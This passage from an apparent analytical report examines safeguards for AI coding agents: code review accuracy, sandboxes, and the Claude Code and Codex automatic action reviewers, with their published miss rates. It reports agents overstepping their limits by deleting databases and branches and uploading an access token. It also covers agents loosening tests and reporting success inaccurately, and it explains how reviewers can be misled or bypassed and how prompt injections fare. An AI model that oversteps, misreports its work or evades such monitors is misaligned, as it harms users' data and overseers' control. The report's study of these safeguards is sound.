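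Smaller trials have had mixed results. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that asking three models to think of tests first worked better than four other ways of prompting them on short programming problems. A survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, describes trials of two test-driven skills in Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5. One skill raised the pass rate on 14 tasks from 21.4 to 28.6 per cent, and the other lowered it on ten tasks from 80 to 70 per cent, each a change equivalent to one task.

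These experiments give little reason to expect a large benefit from the instruction alone. None of them had a person write or approve the tests before the agent started, which would address misreadings more directly.

### Does it matter who reviews the code?

Practitioners who describe their routines often recommend having an AI tool review the code, but few respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey did so. The reviewer can be the same agent in the same session, the same model with a fresh context, or a different model.

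An agent that reviews its work in the same session has the full history of that work, including any mistaken assumptions behind its errors. The agents in *FeatureArc* kept one session for each feature. In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failed one, they did not notice the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so they had more trouble noticing errors than repairing them. However, nobody had asked them to review their earlier work, and they might have found more errors if asked.

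A fresh context removes that history, but that alone doesn't seem to be enough. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests and started a new conversation for each request. Depending on the model, the agents repaired only 8 to 30 per cent of newly failing hidden tests at the next request. In a separate comparison, restarting on the same code without reporting a failure brought no improvement.

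These agents also had new work to do. To test review directly, the researchers took 109 wrong and 109 correct implementations from each of the ten models. Every model then judged all 2,180, including its own, without being told which model had written each one.

Four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong code. Three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct code. No model scored above 0.15 on a standard measure of such judgements, the share of wrong code rejected minus the share of correct code rejected, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

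In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 changes are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 65 per cent of the wrong ones and 50 per cent of the correct ones, which gives a score of 0.15. The reviewer rejects 13 wrong changes and 40 correct ones, so about three out of four rejections are false alarms.

The experiment was a hard test for the AI reviewers because the agents had submitted all this code as finished, so any errors they had noticed were already gone. The results are therefore a good guide to whether AI reviewers find the errors that remain after a capable agent has checked its own work, but not to how well they find careless mistakes in general.

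A much smaller test had the opposite result. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 pairs of programs with formal specifications and proofs. One version in each pair had a defect that a proof checker could not detect, such as an added rule that bypassed a faulty program and supplied the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions.

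With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76 per cent, but that would still be far higher than the reviewers' rate in the larger experiment. The task was also more favourable, because the researchers had planted the defects themselves and their audits looked for particular weaknesses, such as unjustified assumptions and missing inputs. A reviewer probably does better when asked specific questions than when asked whether the code is correct, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

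Models may also favor their own work, but lenient self-review alone doesn't establish this. The research system that Kapoor and colleagues tested at Princeton reviewed its own papers too leniently, but it might be just as lenient with other papers. Seven of Cuadron and Gupta's ten models were lenient without being told whose code they were reading. Evidence of favoritism would require a model to accept more of its own wrong code than of equally wrong code by others.

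### When two reviewers miss the same faults

A different model helps most when it makes different mistakes, but some evidence suggests that current models often fail in the same places. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, all ten models failed to complete the same 16 per cent of the 280 sequences (about 45) on the first attempt. If the models had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one such sequence. The experiment tested writing code rather than reviewing it, but many models may also overlook the errors that many models make.

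An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of faults. If *p* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The *p*² term is the share of faults both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent, and the rest is the extra overlap from missing the same things. With *p* at 0.4 and *r* at 0, 16 per cent of faults pass both reviewers. With *r* at 0.5, the share is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, or 28 per cent.

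| Correlation | Faults the first reviewer misses, out of 100 | Of those, caught by the second | Faults that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers' errors halves what the second reviewer adds. A second reviewer also raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good changes and either can block a change, together they block 36 per cent of good changes when their errors are independent and 28 per cent when the correlation is 0.5.

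Using another vendor's model may lower the correlation, but isn't guaranteed to. Liang and colleagues point out that agents with separate roles may still share a model, a context or an incorrect specification.

### What developers do with AI review comments

Experiments with hidden tests can measure whether a reviewer is right, while records from real projects mostly show how people respond to its comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved when someone on the project had marked the discussion resolved on GitHub. By that measure, 72.9 per cent of Copilot's comments were resolved, 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's.

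These figures don't show that Copilot is the best reviewer. About 88 per cent of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18 per cent of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's comments were about documentation or alternative approaches, and a suggestion to reword an explanation is easier to accept than a claim that the program is broken.

To learn why developers refused comments, the researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved ones. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment. The most common reason for refusing, given in 112 discussions, was that the code was intentional, often because of something about the project that the agent couldn't see. In another 67, developers said the agent was wrong. For example, one agent warned that removing some Java setup steps would break the build, but those steps had never existed.

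Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had any reply, so the reasons given in those replies may not be typical of the comments that developers ignored.

Developers can apply a plausible but mistaken suggestion, or mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, so a resolved comment wasn't necessarily right. The strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included replacement code that the developer could apply directly. Perhaps agents offer it when they have found a clear problem, but developers may also accept whatever takes least effort. Rejected comments may also have been correct, and counting comments misses the faults that the reviewer never mentioned.

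### What the checks cost

The cost of agents' tests varies widely. Liang and colleagues describe trials of two test-driven skills, one of which raised average use from 83,000 to 148,000 tokens per task, while the other lowered it from 374,000 to 236,000. In *SpecGuardBench*, writing a set of checks for one requirement cost between $0.43 and $1.79. That is cheap for a payment system, but writing checks for every small requirement in a large project would be expensive.

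False alarms also cost money, because an agent may try to fix code that already works. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a weak model acting as tester kept giving wrong verdicts, so the coding agent used its feedback allowance on needless repairs before it reached the real defects. Cuadron and Gupta found less harm when they rejected correct work at random. About 98 per cent of the unnecessary repair attempts left the code working, and rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the share of completed sequences by at most 2 percentage points. Their agents had only one repair attempt after each rejection, which probably limited the damage.

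Human review is harder to scale. Earlier research cited by Cynthia and colleagues found that developers spend 10 to 15 per cent of their time on it. The typical complete feature in *FeatureArc* changed 1,453 lines of source code, excluding tests. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one careful reading would take nearly five hours. Neither figure measures how many faults a person would find.

People can save time by reviewing something smaller than the code. The expert who checked the 12 pairs of proofs for Zhai and colleagues reported that it took about an hour. Those programs were short, but the same approach could work for tests. A developer who read only the expected results in the shop's tests would see "3 April" beside a supplier file and could object without reading the function.

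### When a check adds information

To test what agents lack, Cuadron and Gupta responded to a failed request with a single message saying that verification had failed, then allowed the agent one attempt at repair. Agents fixed between a third and a half of their errors. Sending this message throughout the 20-request sequences raised completion by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. It also added 47 to 294 model calls per sequence and led to more sequences where a previously passing test broke.

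Naming the failing tests once helped as much as repeating the bare message for about three rounds. The agents could evidently repair many errors they had not found themselves.

An agent's own test is informative when the result can contradict what the agent believes. A test of whether the program crashes on an empty file can do this, because the result doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. When a test depends on what something means, such as which date the supplier intended, the expected result has to come from outside the agent's reading of the task, for example from an existing test, a user's example or a real file. Some test cases should also stay hidden, and the agent must not be able to change the test, or it could write code that works only for the cases it can see.

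A separate agent can supply useful tests if it works from the task instead of the finished code. For 41 recent programming-contest problems, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had an agent build test inputs and compared them with existing sets. The agent's inputs covered 95.2 per cent of a pool of faulty solutions, compared with 80.9 per cent for the best existing set. These figures rank the sets against each other and are not absolute detection rates. Contest problems also come with precise descriptions, which most requests to a coding agent lack.

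An AI reviewer adds information when it has evidence the author didn't use, or when it works out its own answer, as the second model did in Wallsten's broadband study. A reviewer that reads only the diff and the original request can still find a loosened test or a forgotten case. But if the request never mentioned the American supplier, the diff will look correct to any model that assumes the request is complete. Testing the code on one real delivery file with a known arrival date would expose the mistake.

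## Which safeguards do the tools now include, and which are switched on?

Claude Code and Codex offer most of the recurring safeguards, but the ones on by default mainly guard against dangerous actions. Users have to switch on plan approval and separate review, and whether an agent tests its work depends largely on the model and its instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also built automatic reviewers that can replace approval prompts. Anthropic's is now the default in Claude Code, while OpenAI's was still optional in mid-2026.

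### What works without configuration

The Claude Code column in the table follows Anthropic's *Permission modes* and related documentation from late 2026, which covers versions up to 2.1.302. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Codex Manual* as of June 2026. Codex had reached version 0.170.0 by 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so some of its defaults may have changed since June.

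| Safeguard | Claude Code, up to version 2.1.302 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Built-in instruction, not enforced | Depends on the model and the instructions |
| Plan approval | Available | Available |
| Isolation from the rest of the machine | Available | On |
| Approval of risky actions | On, by an automatic reviewer | On, by the user; automatic reviewer available |
| Checkpoints | On for direct file edits | Left to version control |
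| Separate review | Available | Available |
| Action log | On, as a local transcript | On, as a saved session; export to monitoring software is off |

Some safeguards that are switched on have large gaps. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user prompt and keeps the 100 most recent, but Anthropic warns that checkpoints miss changes made by shell commands and by most subagents. OpenAI instead advises Codex users to commit often. Codex's sandbox makes the project's version history read-only, so an agent can't erase earlier versions unless someone lets it run a command outside the sandbox.

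That sandbox is on by default. It lets commands write only to the project and temporary folders, and blocks network access. Claude Code's equivalent is off by default and doesn't run natively on Windows. Anthropic explains that, when enabled, it covers shell commands but not Claude's own file tools or MCP servers. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead, so anyone relying on the sandbox needs to check that it is running.

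Neither Claude nor Codex has to pass tests before finishing unless the user adds that requirement. Anthropic says that Claude already acts on some of a project's test results and error messages, and offers a /verify skill that runs the application and observes the change. According to OpenAI's manual, Codex can test and review its own work, but only if it has been told what "good" looks like.

Separate review also takes some effort to set up. Claude Code users can run a /code-review command, which starts a reviewer with its own context. Companies can pay for a service, described in Anthropic's *Code Review*, in which several agents examine each pull request. A review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, which may be one reason it isn't automatic for everyone. By default, the service looks for bugs but not missing tests. It never blocks a merge, so a team that wants a check that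 does has to build one from the results.

A default check sometimes depends on the other software an agent uses. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment on outdated packages, Claude Code 2.1.287 never chose an outdated version in 30 valid runs with npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python. The usual commands for adding those packages look up the newest release automatically. The agent always chose an outdated version for GitHub Actions, which has no such command. Whether the same model chose a current version therefore seemed to depend on which command was available.

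GitHub Copilot and Cursor also let users add enforced checks through hooks. When Galster and colleagues compared tools in February 2026, both supported hooks, as did Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but Codex did not. Support for hooks means a team can add its own checks, but it doesn't show what the tool checks by default.

### What the defaults would catch

In the online shop, the agent found a database password and used it to rewrite old orders. If the database is on another machine, Codex's sandbox blocks the connection until the developer approves the agent's request, which the developer may well do.

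Claude Code has no such barrier by default, so the outcome depends on the automatic reviewer. The reviewer's standard rules block production migrations, but they allow an agent to read a project's file of passwords and use each one with its intended service. The reviewer would have to determine whether "fix the date bug" includes correcting stored orders.

Neither tool's default approvals would catch the date mistake. Both let the agent edit project files without asking, so it could also loosen the supplier test. Auto mode has a rule against disabling tests that guard security, but the rule doesn't cover a test of American dates, and the reviewer doesn't check ordinary edits inside the project anyway.

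The same is true of research. In either tool, an agent can add a fabricated reference to a draft without approval, because it is only editing a text file.

### Why vendors replaced approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user before every file change and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the company built auto mode as an alternative because users mostly clicked through these prompts or turned them off.

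OpenAI describes the same problem in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Users frustrated by approval prompts switched to full access, approved commands they didn't understand, or wrote rules that were far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command that began with "python". One employee had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

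Vendors also have a commercial reason to remove prompts, because agents that don't stop can do more work. Anthropic says company users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, though keen users may have adopted it first.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except any that would let the agent run arbitrary code. It then allows the agent to read files and edit those in the project. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether the action may run. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks it again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms.

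The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue its way past the check, and the results to guard against prompt injection. But this means the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent asks to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

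When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

Codex's Auto-review only checks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox or using the network. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three, compared with the 720 prompts that manual approval would have produced.

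OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI added a command-line option for turning on Auto-review without editing a settings file. This suggests that Auto-review was still optional then.

### How often the automatic reviewers are wrong

Both companies have published error rates for their reviewers.

| Test | Reviewer | Result |
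|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Auto mode, March 2026 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Auto mode, March 2026 | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Auto mode, March 2026 | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to professional testers | Auto mode, August 2026 | Missed 11% |
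| Invented actions that went beyond the user's request | Auto-review, April 2026 | Missed 9.7% |
| Invented prompt injections, all categories | Auto-review, April 2026 | Missed 9.8% |

The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary work because it comes from actions agents actually attempted. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

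Even with a low false-alarm rate, the classifier can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would block about eight of those and 40 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be unnecessary. An unnecessary block usually leads only to another attempt, which is more tolerable than interrupting the user.

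Anthropic's case for changing the default rests mainly on the experiment in which professional testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. A developer who reads every command closely could still do better than auto mode, and Anthropic says the change is "arguably a regression" for such a person.

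Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and may have given the agents different kinds of work. A model also graded the harm, and rates among flagged sessions are a poor guide to rates across all sessions.

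Results also depend on how hard the cases are. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past auto mode, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, auto mode also caught about half of those it had missed before. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test that found a miss rate of 81 per cent across 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because many risky changes were file edits that the classifier never received.

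Neither vendor presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped, and that it can't detect anything an agent does inside the sandbox.

### From user practice to product

Users' behaviour clearly influenced the move away from approval prompts. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Anthropic introduced sandboxing in October 2025 so that Claude could work with fewer prompts. Auto mode followed in March 2026. After the change of default in August, version 2.1.283 extended it to interactive sessions on nearly all plans. Users mostly showed that the old default had failed, and Anthropic designed the replacement.

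It is harder to say who influenced whom on separate review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, argues that agents now produce more code than people can check thoroughly (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025). Anthropic launched its review service on 9 March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) says that code output per engineer had grown by 200 per cent in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that customers reported the same problem every week. Anthropic was already using the system on nearly all its own pull requests. Vendors' engineers are heavy users of these tools, so a feature that comes from user practice may not have come from customers.

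The history of skills for verifying work is even less certain. Anthropic's /verify skill shares its name with a community skill in ytrofr's *Claude Code Guide*, which runs checks and reports whether each passed. The guide is undated, so either skill could have come first, and "verify" is an obvious name. ClaudeKit's *Code Review Skill*, also undated, requires evidence before any claim of success and warns against committing code without "fresh verification". Vincent's *Superpowers*, released in October 2025, uses the same phrase, so one may have borrowed from the other. Anthropic's advice to turn manual checks into skills came in July 2026, nine months after *Superpowers*, but this doesn't show that the package inspired it.

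Some of auto mode's rules closely match well-known incidents. By default, it blocks "terraform destroy", the command that deleted DataTalks.Club's database in February 2026. Anthropic doesn't explain this in its documentation, and the rule may have come from the company's own log of incidents, which includes an agent that tried to run a migration on a production database. A user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous before the classifier will lift such a block, which might have made Grigorev look again. He might still have lost the database, though, since he had approved the command without realising what it covered. The origin of Replit's change is much clearer, because its chief executive announced the separation of databases while confirming the loss.

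Vendors also use checks internally that their customers have to switch on. OpenAI says Codex reviews all of its own pull requests. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings that turn on Auto-review, require the sandbox and limit network access to approved destinations. These choices are good evidence that vendors find the checks useful, but weaker evidence that every customer should have them by default, because a large company can more easily afford the reviews and has staff to maintain the list of approved destinations.

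### What vendors still leave to the model

The harness cannot enforce every rule, so both vendors also rely on the model's training and instructions. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. In Codex's full-access mode the harness enforces no limits, but Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI has trained the model to obey its policy.

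Training can make models much more resistant to prompt injection. In tests for Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injections ten times each against several models. With permission checks turned off, an average of 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but this is weak evidence that the classifier helped, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03 per cent with full access to 5.83 per cent.

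Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The attacks also reached the agents through a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built without the protections in the vendors' own browser extensions.

Staying within the request is harder to train and to measure. Anthropic says it documented cases of Claude taking unwanted initiative in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's behaviour and safety. The company's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a project, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user would approve.

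In auto mode, written instructions are now partly enforced, because the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md and the user's messages. If a user says "don't push", it should block a push it would otherwise allow. A second model would therefore have checked actions against a code freeze like Lemkin's. But the instruction can drop out of the classifier's input when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a permission rule for anything that must not happen.

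Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification. That suits someone who wants to leave an agent running, but most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous. An agent can guess wrong without doing anything dangerous, and the classifier is not designed to stop that.

Honest reporting depends even more on the model. The classifier doesn't receive what Claude writes to the user, so it can't compare "all tests pass" with the test results. It does review subagents' final reports, but it looks for security problems. OpenAI's manual also leaves this to the user, who in its bug-fixing example has to ask Codex to run the checks and "report the commands and results".

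## Should recurring safeguards become defaults, and in the model or the harness?

Most of the recurring safeguards should be defaults in some form, because people change few default settings and many users need the same protection. But a default check takes up everyone's time, so it is worthwhile only where mistakes are common or serious enough. Where to build a check depends on what it has to do. Honest reporting and staying within the request depend mainly on the model's training, while the harness should limit destructive actions. Each project has to supply its own tests, and the user or their organisation has to decide how serious a mistake would be.

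### Most people change few settings

*Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (Mackay, 1991) followed 51 staff of a campus computing project at MIT for four months to learn why people do or don't customize their software. Lack of time stopped 63 per cent of them, and 33 per cent found the software too hard to modify. Mackay gives the example of someone with a report due at five o'clock. A new setting might save her 20 minutes, but she gains nothing by finishing early, and if the change goes wrong she may miss the deadline.

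People were most likely to customise software when they were first learning it and knew least about what they needed. Later, something usually had to prompt them, most often noticing that they kept repeating the same steps or wanting to undo the effects of a system update (43 per cent each). If coding tools are similar, developers will tend to add a test hook after an agent has failed several times, and newcomers will go without one.

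Research in other fields also suggests that defaults matter. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 results from studies that compared opt-out with opt-in choices. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect varied widely, and in 12 of the 58 results it was absent or reversed. Defaults had more effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and users probably see a vendor's setting as both.

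*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) criticises researchers for treating the effects of defaults as "law-like". In its four experiments, defaults mattered more to people who had to decide quickly and made little or no difference to people with more time. Someone who installs a coding tool to finish a task probably spends little time on its settings, but none of the experiments tested that.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, use of reasoning models rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. Many people had evidently not been choosing the slower model themselves, though the figures don't show that they wanted it.

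Developers do change settings they care about. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 27 per cent usually kept their tool's default model, and 73 per cent matched the model to the difficulty of the task. But unlike a poor choice of model, which affects every answer, a missing check goes unnoticed until something breaks.

### Experienced users meet problems first

If most people change nothing until they have a problem, vendors can learn from those who have already had it. Von Hippel (1986) argued in *Lead Users* that most customers in fast-changing fields lack the experience to say what they will need. He proposed studying "lead users", who face a need months or years before the rest of the market and have a lot to gain from meeting it. Users often build what they need as well as describe it. Von Hippel and Urban (1988) cite earlier research in which users had developed 82 per cent of the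 commercial scientific instruments studied.

*Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes a test of the idea with software for designing circuit boards. Of 136 users who answered a questionnaire, 38 fitted the profile of lead users, and 87 per cent of those had built their own system, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Experts from five lead-user firms then specified a better system, using only features that at least one of them had already built.

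The researchers sent descriptions of several systems, all at the same price, to a wider group and got 71 usable replies. Among ordinary users, 80.5 per cent ranked the lead users' design first and 2.8 per cent chose the best commercial product. Only 5.6 per cent chose another lead user's invention, a system for boards that curve to fit odd spaces, which hardly anyone but its inventor needed.

Both designs came from lead users, so a manufacturer could not use their origin to decide which one to sell and had to ask ordinary customers. This test was limited because people ranked descriptions, and fewer than half of those contacted gave usable answers.

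Developers who publish elaborate workflows clearly have a lot to gain from better checks, but it is harder to know whether others will come to need the same ones. Von Hippel's method starts by identifying a trend, and in coding the obvious trend is towards longer tasks and wider access for agents. Restricted permissions suit that trend, so they are likely to become useful to more people. A routine for coordinating ten agents at once may remain useful to only a few.

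### What a workaround indicates

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on about 300 articles to explain why people depart from the official way of working. Alter defines a workaround roughly as a deliberate change that gets past an obstacle to someone's goals. One common cause is technology that fits the work badly. For example, staff at a community college counted records by hand because they didn't trust the computer's totals. A developer who reruns the tests after an agent reports success is doing much the same.

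Workarounds can also create new hazards. People switch off alarms that sound too often, and at an AT&T switching station, disabled battery alarms helped turn a manageable power cut into a failure that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. The popularity of Claude Code's option to skip permission checks was a sign that the prompts interrupted people too much, but the option also removed a barrier protecting Grigorev's database.

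The right response to a workaround may therefore be to remove the obstacle, and making the workaround standard could be a mistake. Anthropic replaced the prompts with an automatic reviewer instead of skipping the checks by default.

Workarounds can also outlast the problem they solve. Alter cites a factory where engineers installed a temporary manual fix for a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on the fix and wouldn't let the engineers remove it, so the factory never made full use of the machine's precision. A context file can similarly preserve a correction for a weakness that newer models no longer have. Before adopting a popular rule, a vendor should check that current models still need it.

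Research on workarounds supports only a loose analogy with users' safeguards. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers use the word "workaround" for different things, which casts doubt on some of the theory. Many recurring safeguards also predate coding agents, so using them doesn't necessarily mean that the tool is at fault. According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, an organisation with a suitable process can turn employees' workarounds into official practice or redesign the technology behind them. It seems reasonable that vendors should attempt the same with users' safeguards.

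### Objections to copying users' checks

People who publish their workflows are not typical users and may not know what typical users need. In *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990), Mackay found that a few skilled engineers produced many of the settings files that colleagues copied, and that these engineers did not try to find out whether the files were useful to others. In one office, someone adopted an expert's entire set of almost 100 rules for sorting email, found them unsuitable and stopped using the software for many months.

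Mackay also identified "translators", less technical people who adapted files to what their colleagues needed. A vendor turning an expert's workflow into a default must adapt it in the same way, then test the result on ordinary users. Vendors therefore have good reason not to copy published workflows whole, but the objection is a weak reason to ignore them.

The freedom developers want agents to have also varies far more between developers than between activities, so any single level of autonomy is hard to defend as a default. Honest reporting is easier to defend, because a developer who wants an agent to work alone all night has at least as much use for an honest report as one who watches every step. Some of the disagreement about autonomy may also be habit. Wu and colleagues note that many tools set permissions for a whole session or project, which discourages people from treating a documentation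 change and a database change differently.

A check can also be popular but ineffective. Approval prompts and written instructions to verify work are common, and both often failed in experiments. A check's popularity can help a vendor find the failure that worries people, but the vendor still has to test whether the remedy works.

A default also takes time from every user. OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan on 11 December, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder cites a source who said the feature had reduced daily use because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Reasoning models also cost OpenAI more to run.

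Claude Code's users, however, objected to a similar change. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made it appear frozen. Users said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and choose less effort for simple tasks, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also planned to test high effort as the default for its business plans, despite the extra cost and delay. The two cases are consistent if a wrong answer is usually a bigger problem for a developer than for someone asking ChatGPT a casual question.

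Finally, people may look less carefully once they know a check is running. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures. Better checks could therefore leave users worse at finding the errors that remain. A vendor can reduce this risk by showing what a check covered. If the tool reports "Ran 212 tests, none of which read supplier files" instead of showing a green tick, the developer of the online shop knows where to look.

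### When a default check is worthwhile

These objections mostly concern quantities, so it helps to compare them in one unit. A default check saves time overall when

p·q·H > c + f·a

where

- **p** is the chance that a task contains a serious error;
- **q** is the share of those errors that the check catches and the user would otherwise have missed;
- **H** is the harm from one such error, in minutes;
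- **c** is the time the check adds to every task, in minutes;
- **f** is the share of tasks on which it raises a false alarm;
- **a** is the time each false alarm costs, in minutes.

The left side is the harm the check prevents on an average task, and the right side is the burden it adds. Suppose 8 per cent of tasks contain a serious error and the check catches 60 per cent of those. The check takes two minutes, and one task in ten brings a false alarm that wastes ten minutes. The first two rows of the table use these invented values, and the last two each change one of them.

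| Case | Harm prevented per task | Cost per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs two hours (H = 120) | 5.76 minutes | 3 minutes | Gain of 2.76 |
| An error costs half an hour (H = 30) | 1.44 minutes | 3 minutes | Loss of 1.56 |
| Two hours, but the check catches only 30 per cent | 2.88 minutes | 3 minutes | Loss of 0.12 |
| Two hours, but only 2 per cent of tasks contain an error | 1.44 minutes | 3 minutes | Loss of 1.56 |

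With the original values, the check saves as much time as it takes when an error wastes 62.5 minutes. The third case could describe an AI reviewer that misses many of the same errors as the agent. The fourth could describe a better model, so a vendor should reconsider its defaults as models improve.

A vendor doesn't know how much time each user will lose to an error. If an error wastes two hours on some tasks and half an hour on the rest, checking every task saves time on average when more than 36 per cent of tasks are ones where an error wastes two hours. A tool that can tell the two kinds of task apart should check only the ones with the longer loss.

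The rule can also account for developers paying less attention. Suppose a developer would have caught half of the errors by reading the code, but reads less carefully once the check is on and catches only a fifth of the errors the check misses. Out of 100 errors, the check catches 60 and the developer another eight. That is 18 more than the developer would have caught alone, so q is 0.18 and the check prevents 1.73 minutes of harm but takes three minutes. It is still worthwhile if the developer saves at least 1.3 minutes by reading less, which they may well do.

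The rule can also include fees. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, a $20 review from Anthropic's paid service costs as much as 20 minutes of work. With the other values unchanged, the review is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than seven hours of the developer's time. An error that expensive is plausible in a payment system but not in a typical change to a personal website.

A very quick check can save time even when the disasters it prevents are rare. Suppose one agent action in 10,000 would lose a user 24 hours, about as long as DataTalks.Club waited for its data. At the error rates Anthropic published in March 2026, its automatic reviewer would catch 83 per cent of such actions and wrongly block 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. If each false alarm takes a minute to resolve, the reviewer saves time overall as long as it takes less than about seven seconds per action.

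The rule has two important weaknesses. It treats a small chance of a ruinous loss the same as frequent small losses, although a business may survive only the small ones. It also adds up everyone's time, even though the person who waits for a check may not be the person it protects. For example, Grigorev saved a few minutes by letting the agent run Terraform, but his students nearly lost their homework.

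### Where each default belongs

A check that looks worthwhile is best trained into the model if it requires understanding the request. The harness is better for rules that must hold every time and that software can check. Facts about a project should go in its configuration, and the people who will bear the consequences should decide how much risk is acceptable.

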